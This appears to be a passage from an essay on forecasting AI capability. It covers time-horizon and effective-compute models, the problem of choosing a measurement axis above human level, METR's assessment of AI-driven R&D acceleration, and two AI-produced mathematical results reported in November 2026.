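| Effective compute to the share of coding already automated | An assumed S-shaped curve that reaches 100% at the Automated Coder |
| Effective compute to research taste | How fast past AI systems crossed the human range on various measures |
| Research taste to the value of an experiment | Judgments about human researchers, including a survey with 12 responses |

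The forecasters write that data support only some of the values and that the rest are intuitive guesses. Two of them, Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, use different settings and adjust the results by judgment.

The shape of the curve matters a lot at the last link. The model assumes that the value a researcher gets from each experiment grows by the same factor with every SD, reaching 3.7 times the median at about 3.1 SDs above it. The tenth best of two million researchers would then get about 6 times as much as the median. After six more OOMs, that would rise to 12 times on the curve with a ceiling, 23 times by the rank rule and 135 times at 1.2 SDs per OOM. The model also caps taste, which would lower the largest figure.

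With Lifland's median settings, improvements in taste alone can't sustain an acceleration, because each doubling of research speed takes 20% longer than the last. But in 38% of the simulations, each doubling takes less time than the last. The rate at which taste improves above the human range is one of the main differences between the two outcomes, and one of the quantities with the least evidence.

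In the model, superintelligence means an AI whose lead over the best humans is twice their lead over the median professional. For a profession of two million people, that is about 14.7 SDs above the median. A system at the level of the tenth best human would need 8.5 more OOMs to reach this point at 1.2 SDs per OOM, or 33 more by the rank rule, and would never reach it on the curve with a ceiling.

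The link from time horizon to automated coding is also weak. Kokotajlo asks whether a one-month horizon would be enough or a 100-year horizon would be needed. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticizes the model for being too sensitive to the horizon trend. Changing how much easier or harder each doubling gets can move the predicted date of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. The note's own model has 8 parameters instead of 33 and doesn't use time horizons. In most of its simulations, AI software becomes a thousand to ten million times as efficient by 2035, and research output rises 300-fold to 3,000-fold.

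Kokotajlo prefers a trend in which doublings get easier, because an AI that outperforms people on tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon. METR's original paper on the measure, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), accepts that a fully general AI would have an infinite horizon but adds that this does not make it arbitrarily capable. An AI with an infinite horizon could finish any task that people can, however long they take, so a merely competent AI that never got stuck would have one. Time horizons therefore can't distinguish that AI from a far more capable one, and a task that nobody has completed has no human time to compare with.

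### Time horizon as a power of effective compute

Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker examined the link between compute and time horizon in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They begin with a general formula:

time horizon = F(A × C)

The model treats the time horizon as F(A × C), where C is training compute, A is the efficiency multiplier, and F is an unknown function. The model also assumes that the compute spent on experiments determines how fast A grows, which rules out rapid software progress on a fixed stock of chips. Time horizons and compute both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025. Under these assumptions, F must therefore be a power law, so each tenfold increase in effective compute multiplies the horizon by the same factor. If compute then grows at half its previous rate, the horizon does too.

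Whitfill, Snodin and Becker tested the power law on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within each family share the same methods and differ mainly in compute. The researchers inferred most of the models' horizons from benchmark scores instead of measuring them. A single slope explained 91% of the variation across about four OOMs of compute. The ratio of training data to parameters changed with model size, so the researchers repeated the fit using the least compute that could have reached each model's estimated loss, which raised the explained variation to 95%. The estimated slope was 0.454, so ten times the compute makes the horizon about 2.8 times as long.

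The line flattened slightly at the top. A formula that allows the slope to fall as compute grows fits a little better, at 97%. Under OpenAI's spending projections, a slowdown in compute delays a one-week horizon by two years with the power law and by seven with the flattening curve. Two families of models are not enough to choose between the two curves.

Solving the formula for A gives an estimate that methods improved about 3.5-fold a year, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2-fold to 37-fold. Unlike estimates from pretraining loss, this one includes post-training, but it depends on the same two families.

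Time horizons have since grown faster. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, puts the recent growth at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. At a slope of 0.454, threefold growth in the horizon requires effective compute to grow 11-fold a year, and tenfold growth requires 160-fold. If training compute grew 4.4-fold, methods would have had to improve 36-fold in a year to account for the tenfold growth. Reinforcement learning may also have made the horizon rise more steeply with compute, in which case the slope from Llama and Qwen no longer applies. According to the post, growth will probably slow once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of compute spending and companies can no longer scale it up so cheaply.

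At the original slope, six OOMs would multiply the horizon by about 530. Kinniment and colleagues put the horizon of public models at up to 27 hours in November 2026, so it would grow to about 14,000 hours, or seven years of full-time work. An AI with that horizon could complete projects that take a person seven years with a 50% success rate, but it might not be able to do anything that people can't.

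### The missing vertical axis

The same history can look different when measured in SDs, ECI points or time horizons. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no available measure makes a good vertical axis for a graph of AI capability. Claims that progress is exponential or slowing down require an interval scale, one with equal steps. To provide one, a measure must precisely track the thing it measures, and that thing must be nearly identical to what people care about.

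Time horizons are his clearest example. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 had one of 719. If capability rose in proportion to the horizon, this one minor update would be a bigger advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5, which few people believe. Lewis found that the logarithm of the horizon rises almost linearly with the raw share of METR's tasks that a model completes, and that the horizon doubles with each extra 6 percentage points. Part of the exponential growth may therefore reflect how human working time rises with difficulty. A hard problem can take a person hundreds of times as long as an easy one without being hundreds of times as hard in any other sense.

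He also questions the ECI, because people design benchmarks to tell current models apart. Benchmarks released since 2024 separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as earlier ones. Many of them test the math, coding and multi-step reasoning that reasoning models were built for, so the index could have sped up in 2024 partly because the tests changed. METR's suite also joins short tasks to longer ones that may separate models more sharply, and the join falls at about the same point in the trend. If so, the two measures would share a distortion, so they would not confirm each other. He says this evidence is far from conclusive.

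The objection leaves rankings intact, as Lewis accepts, and he thinks people can also judge that some gaps are larger than others. A rough index can also support forecasts, as long as they are about something observable. Suppose that as effective compute grew tenfold, the share of a set of tasks that models completed rose from 50% to 70%. Expressing the index in logarithms, SDs or any other unit that keeps the order changes the formula but not the prediction for the next model within the same range.

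Beyond that range, the choice of axis matters again. Forecasters usually extend whichever curve looks straight. A straight line in SDs and a straight line in the logarithm of rank are both simple, but they end 4.2 SDs apart after six OOMs. Experience at human level does not show on which axis the trend will stay straight. Lewis advises arguing about specific outcomes, such as the number of security incidents or the effect on employment, instead of capability in general.

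### What people can measure above human level

A useful measure above human level can't require that a person has already done the task. Contests between AI systems meet this condition, since two programs that beat every human can still play each other. The same approach could work for research. Two systems could each train a model with the same computers and budget, and the one that produced the better model would win. This would rank the systems, but the margin between them would apply only to that kind of contest.

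Checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. A computer can verify a formal proof, time a program or test whether a new training method lowers the loss, even if no person could have produced the result. Other work can't be checked this way. METR's November update included tasks that call for judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A system could therefore be far better than the best humans at proofs but still worse at deciding what to study.

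Adding harder tasks with human timings becomes less practical as models improve. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that within weeks METR estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. There were few very long tasks, and the human times for many of those were guesses. The interval included values that would mean slow progress and values well above her forecast for December.

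Research output per unit of compute would be the most relevant measure for Greenblatt's question. A company could give AI systems a fixed amount of compute for research experiments, record how much they raise the efficiency multiplier, and compare that with what people achieved using the same amount. This doesn't require a human who can match the AI, because the gain can be measured in the trained models.

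METR attempted something broader in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its central finding, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), was that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of about 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI doing AI research. But Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence METR found most informative, and both organizations were very uncertain how to interpret it. The estimate also relies partly on the ECI, so it can't show whether equal steps on that index are equal gains in ability.

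### Two results from November 2026

AI has now gone beyond what any person had done on some mathematical problems. One is how fast a computer can multiply two large matrices, which are grids of numbers. The schoolbook method takes about n³ steps for n-by-n matrices. Decades of human work had lowered the exponent to about 2.37, and many researchers expected the minimum to be 2. In October 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated method with an exponent of 9/4, and in November it published a proof that no method can do better, as Andreas Maier describes in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026).

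The exponent is an unusually good measure because it has a definite meaning and extends past the human record without a change of units. However, such a measure can no longer distinguish stronger systems once one reaches the optimum. Since 9/4 has been proved optimal, every stronger system will tie with this one.

The other result is a proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP that had been open since the late 1970s. Anthropic released an AI-written proof on November 23, and OpenAI followed with its own. Scott Aaronson notes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that both come in a form a computer can check. The close timing might mean that both companies had passed a similar level of ability, or that the first announcement prompted the second.

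No input measure predicted either result. The compute and horizon trends implied that models in late 2026 would be stronger than those of 2025, but neither trend indicated which open problems they would solve. A horizon of 27 hours on software tasks would suggest almost no chance of solving a problem that specialists had failed to solve for more than 40 years. Pachocki forecast that lower loss would bring new capabilities but did not name them, and his forecast appeared after OpenAI had published the faster multiplication method.

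The two proofs can't yet provide a point on a curve either, because the companies chose which problems to try and which successes to announce. The point's position would also depend on the number of failures and the compute spent on each attempt. If mathematicians agreed on a list of open problems in advance, and companies reported every attempt with its training and inference compute, researchers could plot the share solved against effective compute above human level. The problems would need to vary widely in difficulty, because a list that the next model solved completely couldn't measure any improvement in the model after that.
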